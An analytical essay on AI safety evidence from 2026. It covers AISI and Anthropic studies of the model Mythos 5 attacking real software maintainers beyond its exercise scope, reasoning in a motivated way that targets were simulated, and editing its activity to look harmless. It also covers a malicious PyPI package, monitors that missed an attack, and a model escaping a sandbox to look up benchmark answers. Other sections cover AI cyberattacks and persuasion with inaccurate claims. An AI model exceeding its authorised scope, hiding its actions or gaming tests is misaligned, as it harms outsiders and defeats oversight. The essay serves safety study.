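The harm AISI feared required several of these things together. Mythos 5 could not have contacted the maintainer without an internet connection, and the attack would probably not have happened with a different model. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 exceeded the scope of the exercise in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. The comparison is rough because the flawed instructions may not have affected every model equally and the runs were not fully independent.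 One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

### Replaying the attack with more information

A possible defence of Mythos 5 is that it mistook real people for part of the exercise. It was inside a simulation for most of the task, and in its written reasoning it called the people it targeted "personas". If it really made this mistake, clearer information should have stopped it.

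Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. A long task produces more text than a model can work with at once, so the model periodically summarises its record and continues from the summary. The researchers edited the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A separate program simulated realistic responses to the model's commands, so nothing it did reached the internet.

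They first replaced misleading words, for example changing "personas" to "people". Then they added up to 16 clarifications. Some were indirect, such as that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, and others were blunt, such as that the attack would affect real people and that those people were not authorised targets. They ran 25 samples per model at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16.

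Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 clarifications. The researchers also stopped to ask it about the attack, and after about four clarifications it answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Mythos 5 could therefore draw the right conclusion from the evidence, so a lack of capability is a poor explanation for its failure to act on that conclusion during the task.

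The researchers then added a section telling the model not to attack the maintainers and to undo what it had already done. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 samples, which is worrying given how plain the instruction was. But a few lines of text cut the attack rate from 100 to 12 per cent, which suggests that the missing prohibition in July mattered a great deal. A prohibition might work even better in the operator's original instructions, where such limits usually appear.

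Mythos 5's mistakes about the maintainer also tended to support the conclusion that this person was simulated. It often took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. Some of its arguments were circular, such as reasoning that the maintainer could not be a stranger because a proper exercise would never direct it against one. It sometimes treated the date, 2026, as evidence of a fake environment. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument for the maintainer being simulated and found none for the opposite conclusion.

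They call this pattern "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to finish the task. Training may have rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them continue, though the researchers had no access to the training details and describe their evidence for this as indirect. As the attack went on, Mythos 5 said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated. Yet in 18 of 25 runs, the new information it received suggested that the maintainer was real, according to the researchers' classifier model.

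The replays measure whether a model will stop an attack that is already under way. They begin with false accounts in place and further steps listed in the summary, so they don't measure whether a model would start an attack.

### The same scenarios with different models

Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated scenarios to find out how often models start attacking outsiders. In each, a model had a hacking exercise with a stated target, a record of failed attempts and a chance to attack an outsider instead. The cyber filters were off for all eight models. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider, and the main reason in its reasoning when it did not.

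| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
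| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The scenarios and safeguards were the same throughout, so the differences come mainly from the models. More capable models did not always attack more often. Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 as its strongest released models at cyber tasks, yet Mythos 5.1 attempted delivery in about one in 300 runs, compared with three in five for Mythos 5. The two Mythos models differed in their propensity to attack, at least in a test.

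Capability still affects the result. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but its reasoning when it held back was mostly about practical obstacles, so a more skilful model with the same tendency might have gone through with it. The rate rose from 0 for GPT-5.5 to 7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, and Järviniemi and colleagues think growing skill may explain part of the rise. The figure for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, because 153 of its 200 runs reached the text length limit before finishing.

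A model that rarely starts an attack may still continue one. In the replays of the July incident, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5 often continued the attack they had inherited, although they almost never started one in the 100 scenarios. Of the seven models in the main comparison, only Opus 5.5 did not attack. The other six attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm a real person. This gap between the models' answers and their actions depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

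Anthropic's own tests are another reason not to treat these percentages as fixed properties of a model. In September Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security exercises. It then built a replica with no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 per cent of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30 per cent. In AISI's scenarios, the rates for those two newer models had been 1 per cent or below. The two studies measured slightly different things. Mythos 5 did worst in both, but how much worse it did than the newer models depended heavily on the situation.

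### Whether newer models improved or recognised the test

Newer Anthropic models attacked less in both studies, which may mean that they are better aligned. They may also have been more suspicious.

A test may overstate the danger if a model attacks because it thinks its surroundings are fake and expects no victims, or understate it if the model behaves well because it thinks somebody is examining its conduct. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of its runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, which makes its 32 per cent figure hard to interpret. But the attacks went beyond its instructions, whether or not it expected a victim.

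Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs, though it identified one in 45 per cent of cases when they asked it afterwards about the purpose of the exercise. Newer Anthropic models raised the possibility much more often, so the researchers would not confidently attribute those models' lower attack rates to better alignment.

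Anthropic gives more credit to its training. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggested in its October assessment that better alignment training may have contributed to the drop. The company had offered some evidence for this in September, when it reported that adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on a test the training had not included. But Anthropic found no single root cause of the problem, and in its replica the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was. Anthropic knows its training methods far better than AISI does, but it is also judging its own product. The two readings are compatible, since better training and greater suspicion could each account for part of the drop.

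A cleaner experiment would keep the model the same and change only whether it believes it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small version of this, using a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task measured agents' behaviour cut cheating by Fable 5.2 from 34 to 7 per cent, but cheating by the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57 to 53 per cent. If Mythos 5.1 reacts as weakly as Fable 5.1 did, suspicion of being tested is unlikely to explain most of its improvement. This evidence is thin, because peralice calls the work very tentative and cheating on a task is not the same as attacking a stranger.

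In Anthropic's internal audits, by contrast, many transcripts score high for signs that awareness of a test affected something the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the shares with a high score: 32 per cent for Opus 5, 35 for Mythos 5.1, 36 for Opus 5.5 and 43 for Mythos 5.2. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how this awareness changes behaviour, or by how much. Without that information, an outsider cannot tell how far to discount a good result.

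### Human review and its limits

A similar incident, one of the four in Anthropic's September assessment, also involved Mythos 5 and ended worse. Mythos 5 was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes. No maintainer had to approve the package, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. The two exercises differed in other ways, but the contrast suggests that the maintainer's refusal in the AISI case helped prevent a worse outcome. AISI said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

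Technical safeguards could also have helped. Anthropic found that the cyber filters on Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 that it sells to the public, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. AISI stressed that its settings did not reflect how companies release such models to the public. This is only partly reassuring, because invited security organisations get Mythos 5 without those filters, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

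Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. They missed the PyPI attack because they relied on the model's mistaken reasoning that the environment was simulated, which was the fault they were meant to catch. This is a small, real example of the dependence between layers that supporters of the capability argument describe. The failure did not require superhuman skill or any plan to deceive the monitors. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably.

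Testing before release had not revealed the problem either. Anthropic had judged Mythos 5 roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 in alignment, but in AISI's later scenarios Mythos 5 attempted delivery more than seven times as often. Anthropic later said it had never tested an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. It cited the incidents as its reason for no longer calling the risk of catastrophe "very low". They also fit METR's view that the risk is low mainly because the models are limited.

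The fault in Mythos 5 is narrower than the power-seeking in Carlsmith's argument. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in the four incidents it assessed, and AISI likewise attributed the July attack to the agent's pursuit of its task. However, the agent at AISI edited its earlier activity to look harmless, which Anthropic had not seen in its own cases. A model can evidently deceive people and hide what it has done even when its only goal is to finish a puzzle.

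The easiest remedy, however, was in deployment. Blocking internet access would have protected the maintainer from all seven models, whatever their propensities, and AISI now requires its staff to justify such access. In October AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm however the models behave. Anthropic wrote that Claude should behave properly even when other safeguards fail. AISI's rule may be enough in a laboratory, where testers can cut the connection. But a customer who wants an agent to send email or contribute to public software has to leave it open, and then depends much more on the model's restraint and on whoever happens to review its work.

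## The argument that safety depends on use, and the cyberattacks of autumn 2026

The attack in the UK test began when a model went beyond its instructions. But much of the harm that people fear from AI would come from a model obeying a user who has a harmful purpose. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that developers cannot prevent most of this misuse by training better-behaved models. They made this argument in 2024 in *AI safety is not a model property*, and have since expanded it into an account of how AI changes society. The cyberattacks of autumn 2026 are a good test of the argument because they involved real criminals, ordinary victims and models that anyone could obtain.

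### What the model cannot see

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is the phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a dangerous link or attachment. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to look at a document. A colleague or a marketing department could send the same words. The malicious part is the linked page or attached file, and a criminal who wants help with the email has no reason to show it to the model. A model therefore can't reliably refuse to write phishing emails unless it refuses to write emails at all.

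Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern in two other cases. Most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask are about ordinary synthetic biology. And a propagandist doesn't need a model that produces falsehoods. They cite research which found that true but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did. A model could summarise real news stories truthfully, and the propagandist could add the misleading context afterwards.

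A model breaks no rule when it writes the phishing email, so developers have nothing to fix. Jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to break its own rules, are a different problem that developers may eventually fix.

The essay allows a few exceptions, such as sexual abuse material and memorised copyrighted text, where the output is a problem however it is used. It originally also listed sexual images made without the subject's consent, but Narayanan and Kapoor corrected the text after a reader objected that a model cannot detect whether the subject consented. They still think it worthwhile for developers to block all nude images, because little would be lost, whereas a ban on emails would lose a great deal.

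That correction suggests that the argument depends on costs as well as on context. Suppose that a fraction p of some group of similar-looking requests is malicious, that helping with a malicious one adds harm H on average, and that helping with a legitimate one is worth B. Refusing them all is worthwhile if

p × H > (1 − p) × B.

In an invented example, one email request in 1,000 is fraudulent and helping with it adds 200 dollars of losses, while helping with a legitimate email is worth one dollar. Refusing every request would prevent an average of 20 cents of harm per request and lose about a dollar of benefit. But if one biology request in a million came from a terrorist, and helping that person added a billion dollars of expected harm, refusing every biology request would prevent an average of 1,000 dollars of harm per request. Blocking a whole field of questions could then make sense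 even if the model had no information about its users.

Narayanan and Kapoor would probably dispute the size of H. They want analysts to count only marginal risk, meaning harm beyond what the same person could do with existing models and other tools. They also point out that information about pathogens is already online and that the laboratory work is hard. The 2025 trial with novices fits that view for the models available then. It is much less clear that H will stay small as models get better at guiding the laboratory work.

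### Where the defences would go

If the model can't distinguish good uses from bad ones, defences have to be placed where attackers use its output. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of known malicious addresses, which have improved over a couple of decades and work whether a person or a machine wrote the message. A company that hosts a model can also review accounts afterwards. An analyst who can read hundreds of requests from one account, and perhaps knows of an attack that followed, has far more evidence than is available to a model processing a single request.

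The essay still supports adversarial testing, but as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. Narayanan and Kapoor want outsiders to lead the testing, because a developer that found a dangerous use it could not prevent would have to admit that it was releasing the model anyway, and so has a reason not to look very hard.

Safety engineers outside AI have long assessed systems in their context of use, which for a self-driving car includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) call this "downstream" safety and contrast it with the "upstream" safety typical of work on leading AI models, which focuses on whether a model could evade control or explain how to make a bomb.

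However, "outside the model" covers two of the three layers. An AI company's review of its customers' accounts is part of deployment. A hospital's email scanner belongs to social and cultural systems, since the hospital may have no connection with the AI that wrote the message, and its defences depend on its own budget, staff and habits. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore a better case against relying on the model than for deployment in particular. They also concede that downstream defences impose a great cost on the rest of society, and that there is no legal way to make developers pay a share of it.

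### AI as a normal technology

The wider thesis appeared in April 2025, when the Knight First Amendment Institute published Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean minor. They reject treating AI as a separate species that might become superintelligent and act on its own.

Part of the thesis is that capability differs from power, defined as the ability to change one's surroundings. A capable model connected to nothing has no power in this sense. On this view, human power comes largely from accumulated technology and knowledge, which have grown enormously while the brain has barely changed. This is a fair but incomplete answer to the comparison between humans and chimpanzees, because an AI system that can use the same technology could gain the same kind of power.

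They also expect adoption to be slow. They distinguish the invention of a method from the innovation that turns it into a useful product and the diffusion of that product through society. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, gives an example from law: a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens only when law firms adopt the tool in large numbers. In slides about the essay, Narayanan stresses the large gap between models and products, and notes that tests of a model do not show whether a product is useful.

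Finally, people choose how much control to hand over. They can use audits, monitoring, narrow permissions and automatic shut-offs to give a model a job without simply trusting it to behave well. Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to want such controls because an unreliable system has little commercial value.

In their latest statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) leave more room for work on models than the title of the 2024 essay might suggest. They announce a research organisation, STABL, and describe advanced AI as a transformative technology, though they still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than progress in capabilities will. They favour a broad portfolio of defences that includes alignment, and say that resilience, now the most neglected part, must become central. They reject what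 they call technological determinism, the belief that superintelligence will remove the obstacles between a capable model and a changed society. Their dispute with Yudkowsky and Soares is largely about whether those obstacles will remain.

### Agents, speed and downloadable models

One objection is that some agents do harm that no user intended. Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's project during the UK test, and Constantin (2026) writes in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that an earlier Kimi model escaped a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online. Narayanan and Kapoor limited their 2024 essay mainly to misuse and said that its argument applies less strongly to accidents. Their later emphasis on control partly answers the objection, but the UK test suggested that control helps less when an agent needs internet access to do its job.

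Agents also challenge the claim about context. A chatbot in 2024 might have seen only the text of an email. An agent that runs a whole attack writes the email, builds the page it links to and enters the account, so it has most of the evidence. But it may still lack the context to tell whether the attack is authorised. Companies hire security testers, known as red teams, to break into their networks, and these testers do much the same things as criminals. The difference is that the testers have a contract, which a criminal can claim to have. A criminal can also divide the job among several models so that none handles all of it.

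Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is harder to defend when harm is too fast or too permanent for outside defences to handle. Reviewing accounts after a fraud can protect the next victim, but it can't help the victims of a virus that has already spread. Automation can also increase the number of attacks that succeed. If an organisation's defences stop 99 per cent of attacks, 10 out of 1,000 succeed, and 100 succeed if the total rises to 10,000. Most firms can recover from a stolen password, but if a single success could start a pandemic, stopping 99 per cent would not be enough at either volume.

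The reply is to build the defences in advance and to protect the physical steps that no model can skip, such as getting access to laboratories and materials. This is sound in principle, but it relies on institutions acting before the danger arrives, and Kapoor and colleagues themselves say that resilience is the part of the portfolio that most people neglect.

Narayanan and Kapoor suggested in 2024 that if defences belong outside the model, publishing a model's weights for anyone to download may make little difference to safety. They cited joint work which found that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, but a substantial amount in sexual images made without consent. They acknowledged that the company behind a closed model can monitor requests. Baptista (2026) writes in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* that once a model's files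 have spread, its developer is less able to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards. The 2024 essay proposed requiring everyone who hosts a model to watch for misuse, but a criminal who runs one on his own computer is very unlikely to report himself.

Publishing a model's weights is a deployment choice, so a government could regulate it. In October 2026 China proposed to ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and to restrict exports of AI tools that find software flaws, according to Baptista. Once the weights are public, the only remaining protections are the targets' own defences and whatever the developer did to the model before release. Training the model to refuse harmful requests is weak protection, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. Open models therefore strengthen Narayanan and Kapoor's case for protecting targets, but they also give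 developers a reason to limit capability before release.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that organisations in several sectors had suffered incidents. The attackers used agent software designed for red teams, together with either cheap, capable open models or access to closed models bought from illegal resellers. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups are using the most prominent of these programs, which was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission in October. Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, reports that the attacks in Britain caused some downtime and that some attackers gained a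 foothold inside networks for later use.

The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new, and that the agents' tools offered only what a typical attacker could already get. The agents were faster than people, searched more thoroughly, learned immediately from failures and cost little to run. They could now find a forgotten key in minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years. But the agency said that standard good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

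This strongly supports the view that defences should lie outside the model. If organisations had fixed well-known weaknesses, nearly all of these attacks would have failed, whatever the models could do. But fixing those weaknesses is mostly a matter for the social layer rather than AI deployment. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC blames an institutional cause, "tech on the cheap", for leaving British organisations exposed.

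Controls on deployment in the strict sense worked rather badly. Attackers who used open models faced no account review, and those who bought access from resellers evaded the terms on which AI companies sell it. Narayanan and Kapoor had named account monitoring as a notable potential advantage of closed models. It probably still catches careless users, but buying through resellers is one way around it.

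The capability answer better explains why the attacks rose. The old weaknesses were already there in August, so they cannot explain a rise that began in September. What changed was the attackers' agent programs and the models that drive them. As in Lewontin's argument, the best place to intervene need not be what explains the change. Without the models, people could still have exploited the same weaknesses by hand, but the attacks would have been slower, more expensive and presumably fewer.

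It is harder to say how much of the rise came from better models and how much from easier access to them, because the NCSC named the agent programs, the open models and the resellers together. Its statement, as Martin reports it, also gives no count of attacks, so the size of the rise is unclear. The claim about good practice covers only what the agency saw. Current tools are easy to detect because they make a lot of noise on a network. Quieter attacks may be missing from the agency's evidence, and the NCSC warns that future tools may be stealthier.

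The NCSC had forecast something like this. For the period to 2027, it judged it almost certain that most of the less advanced groups would repurpose commercial and open models, and likely that capable open models would make it easier to build similar tools. The 2024 finding that open models added little risk in cybersecurity was about finding flaws automatically, and it may well have been right about the models of that time, but it is a poor guide to late 2026.

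The attacks also complicate the claim that adoption is slow. Criminals can take up a new tool within weeks because they don't need the procurement, legal review and staff training that the organisations they attack do. Martin reports that David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, warned that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. Slow adoption is reassuring if the danger is that institutions will hand over control too quickly, but much less so if they are slow to protect themselves.

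AI also helps defenders. Before the agency reported its marked rise, its chief executive, Richard Horne, said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had received more than a thousand fixes in a month. He credited AI with speeding up both the search for flaws and their repair, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). But a fix protects an organisation only after somebody installs it, and that depends on the organisation's habits and budget. Good practice would prevent nearly all of these attacks, but that is not much evidence that organisations will adopt it, because the NCSC has already been repeating its basic advice for years.

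### A better-defended network

A week after its November warning, the NCSC published another and was noticeably more worried. It was responding to a new test that AISI ran and describes in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks. It imitates the network of a firm with sensitive research and, unlike AISI's earlier ranges, has no planted way in.

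KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke through in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, released only months earlier, never succeeded. The median cost per success was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had spent five months building the range.

Only the model changed between these runs, and the success rate went from zero to 100 per cent, which clearly shows that capability can decide whether an attack succeeds. The range also used many recommended security practices, so the result weakens any hope that good practice will keep stopping nearly all attacks.

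But the test kept the defences fixed, and they were fairly weak in one respect because no security team was watching. The network was also smaller than most company networks, a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, and AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally restrict the models' use for hacking. The NCSC thinks such attacks would probably be detectable, which helps if somebody responds in time. It warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, but thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the latest models could break into some British company networks, particularly those that fall short of its own standards. In Lewontin's terms, AISI filled in one column of the table by testing several models against one set of defences. Testing the same models against an alert security team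 would give better evidence of how far the outside layers can compensate.

The NCSC's remedy is still mostly organisational. It tells organisations to take whatever they can off the internet and install fixes for the rest within hours instead of days. It also expects open models to reach comparable skill during 2027, since AISI's reporting suggests they trail the best closed models by four to six months. The safeguards that AISI switched off for its test are no use against someone who runs an open model at home.

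### What Moonshot achieved by changing the model

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried to deal with this before release. It announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the model had become steadily better at exploiting software flaws as Moonshot extended its training. The company traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the later stage of reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and training reinforces what works. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

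Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the removals. In Moonshot's in-house test, a model gets the source code of a real program, a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and three attempts to take control of the program.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (predecessor) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (rival open model) | 85.7% |
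| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removals | 90.5% |

The comparison isolates one change to the model, which is rare. The change doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But without the removals the score would have risen by 57.2 points over Kimi K3, and the removals reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth. Most of the skill evidently came from general programming ability. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about emails also applies to training, because a developer can't easily remove the ability to attack software while keeping the ability to write and repair it.

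The experiment doesn't show that every change to a model must be this weak. Moonshot wanted a model to compete with the best at programming, and a developer willing to give up some programming ability could have cut further. A score on single, known flaws also doesn't translate directly into harm, since a real attack involves many other steps. The rise that the NCSC dates to September began before K3.1 Pro came out, so this model cannot have started it.

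Moonshot defends the release partly with reasoning similar to Narayanan and Kapoor's. It says that open models help organisations inspect their own software, including old programs that seldom get a security review. It also says that it aims to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. But an attacker who finds the trimmed model too weak can download DeepSeek's, which scored higher on the same test. One developer's restraint therefore gives little protection unless its rivals also hold back, which depends on competition and law.

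Moonshot's rule also limits how much more capable an open model may be than other models, without capping how much hacking skill becomes freely available. If the closed models that broke into Zero Energy remain on sale, Moonshot could publish an equally capable model in 2027 and still follow the rule.

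## Political persuasion: larger models compared with different training and instructions

Persuasion seems to depend less on a model's overall power than hacking does. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) is the largest controlled comparison of what makes AI persuasive. In its experiments, post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent and instructions by up to 27 per cent, while model size and tailoring to the individual had smaller effects.

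In these experiments, "post-training" covers several methods, and the most effective one on open models did not change the persuading model. The results may therefore be weaker evidence than they seem against the view that the main risks come from capabilities.

### What the experiments compared

A longer preprint, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), describes the method. Adults in the UK rated their agreement with a political opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues, and then gave their rating again. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The effect was the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group, which had no persuasive conversation. For example, if the averages were 59 and 50, the effect would be 9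 points. The study had 76,977 participants.

The researchers randomly varied the model, its training, its instructions and the information it had about the participant. The layers in the table follow the boundary rule.

| What changed | Effect in points | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power used in basic training | +1.6 | Model |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | Model |
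| Extra training of open models on persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | Model |
| A second model picks the best of 12 or more replies | +2.3 for open models, +0.6 for commercial ones | Deployment |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | +2.3 | Deployment |
| Tailoring to the individual | +0.4 | Mostly deployment |

The second model in the fourth row is a reward model, which the researchers trained to predict which reply would change a participant's mind the most. With its help, the small open model Llama 3.1 8B went from about 6 points to about 9. Hackenburg and colleagues call this post-training, but Llama's weights stayed the same, so the improvement counts as a deployment effect. The researchers also trained open models on about 9,000 successful conversations, which did change the weights, but they found no clear gain.

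The newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one, and that difference is in the model's weights. OpenAI has not published its methods, but the researchers treat the two versions as equal in size and different only in post-training. The newer version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were probably much larger. This is evidence against size being the main source of persuasive power, but not against the source being in the model itself.

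Lewontin warned that a factor's apparent importance depends on how much it varies, and this applies to model size. The models spanned more than four tenfold increases in computing power, so at 1.6 points per tenfold increase, the trend implies a gap of over 6 points between the smallest and the largest, more than any other row in the table. Hackenburg and colleagues, who were mainly interested in future models, estimated that a hundredfold increase in computing power over the best models of 2025 would add only 3.2 points. That is slightly less than the GPT-4o revision added, and writing a new instruction costs almost nothing.

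In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg says that fine-tuning can make even a tiny model that is easy to obtain match the persuasiveness of huge proprietary ones. This could give many more people access to persuasive AI. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because the reward model that made Llama competitive was a version of GPT-4o trained on more than 56,000 conversations with measured results. A small group might obtain a similar reward model, but it would need much more than a laptop and a free model to do so.

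All these figures measure capability rather than propensity, since the researchers told every model to persuade. A developer or campaigner usually has to decide to use a model this way, and their reasons, such as winning an election, belong to the social layer. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports that seven leading models from 2025 almost always complied when asked to persuade, and mentions a single refusal, by Claude.

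### Many claims, some of them false

Hackenburg and colleagues think that models persuade mainly by supplying a lot of information. When told to use facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across the different instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Telling the model to appeal to a participant's moral values, or to use a technique that begins with a lot of listening, worked less well than simply telling it to be persuasive.

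Accuracy fell as persuasion rose. An AI fact-checker, validated against professionals, rated 81 per cent of all claims as accurate. It rated 62 per cent of the newer GPT-4o's claims as accurate when the model was told to use information, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. In the conversations that the researchers predicted would be most persuasive, the effect reached 15.9 points, and nearly 30 per cent of the claims were inaccurate.

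The false claims seem to be a by-product of pushing models to produce many facts, apparently because they run short of true ones. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its claims became less accurate but it did not become more persuasive. If the false claims are a by-product, a developer could make persuasive models more accurate without making them much less persuasive, although these experiments did not test that.

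*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI was 4.6 points more persuasive than the debaters, and still 4.1 points more persuasive than the 43 who came back after practising against it and seeing what it would have said in their place. But the AI wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

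This is a good counterfactual test of a deployment setting. The limit cut claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, which fits the explanation that the AI persuades by supplying information. It also slowed the conversation and shortened the replies, so the missing claims may not explain all of the lost persuasiveness. The slower AI was still as persuasive as a well-prepared champion, and a campaign could run thousands of copies of it at once.

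### Instructions that help one model and hurt another

Chen and colleagues tried the information instruction on other models and found no overall benefit. Their second experiment, in November 2025, had 6,157 participants and covered two American issues, the minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants. Each figure is the number of percentage points by which a model shifted the share of participants supporting a policy.

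| Model | Told only to persuade | Told to use information |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 was the most persuasive model under one instruction and the least persuasive under the other. Most of the differences are within the margin of error, but GPT-4.1 had shown a similar drop in the first experiment. This is a small version of the table Lewontin wanted, and it suggests that a single figure for "the effect of instructions" can mislead, because the effect depends on which model receives them.

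Chen and colleagues also found that conversations changed minds more when they urged people to do something, but not when they contained more sources and numbers. These features were not assigned at random, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison of instructions. There is more support for the finding that tailoring has a small effect. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one. It also found no clear benefit from interaction, while Hackenburg and colleagues found conversation 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a written message.

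The ranking of methods may also differ for actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models asked people to sign real petitions. In the larger of two studies, a short conversation raised the signing rate by 19.7 percentage points. The information instruction was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst of eight at getting signatures, and the two effects were uncorrelated across conditions. Much of the effect on signing came from people who already agreed with the petition. A study of attitudes alone would miss this effect, because getting supporters to act doesn't require changing their beliefs.

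### Reasons and false claims

Changing someone's mind about the minimum wage does not necessarily change what that person cares about. The values at stake are mainly honesty and the ability to decide for oneself, and whether persuasion harms them depends on how it is done. Good reasons can leave a person better able to decide. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment in which a conversation with ChatGPT corrected participants' mistaken beliefs about economic policy. It is hard to see this kind of persuasion as a threat.

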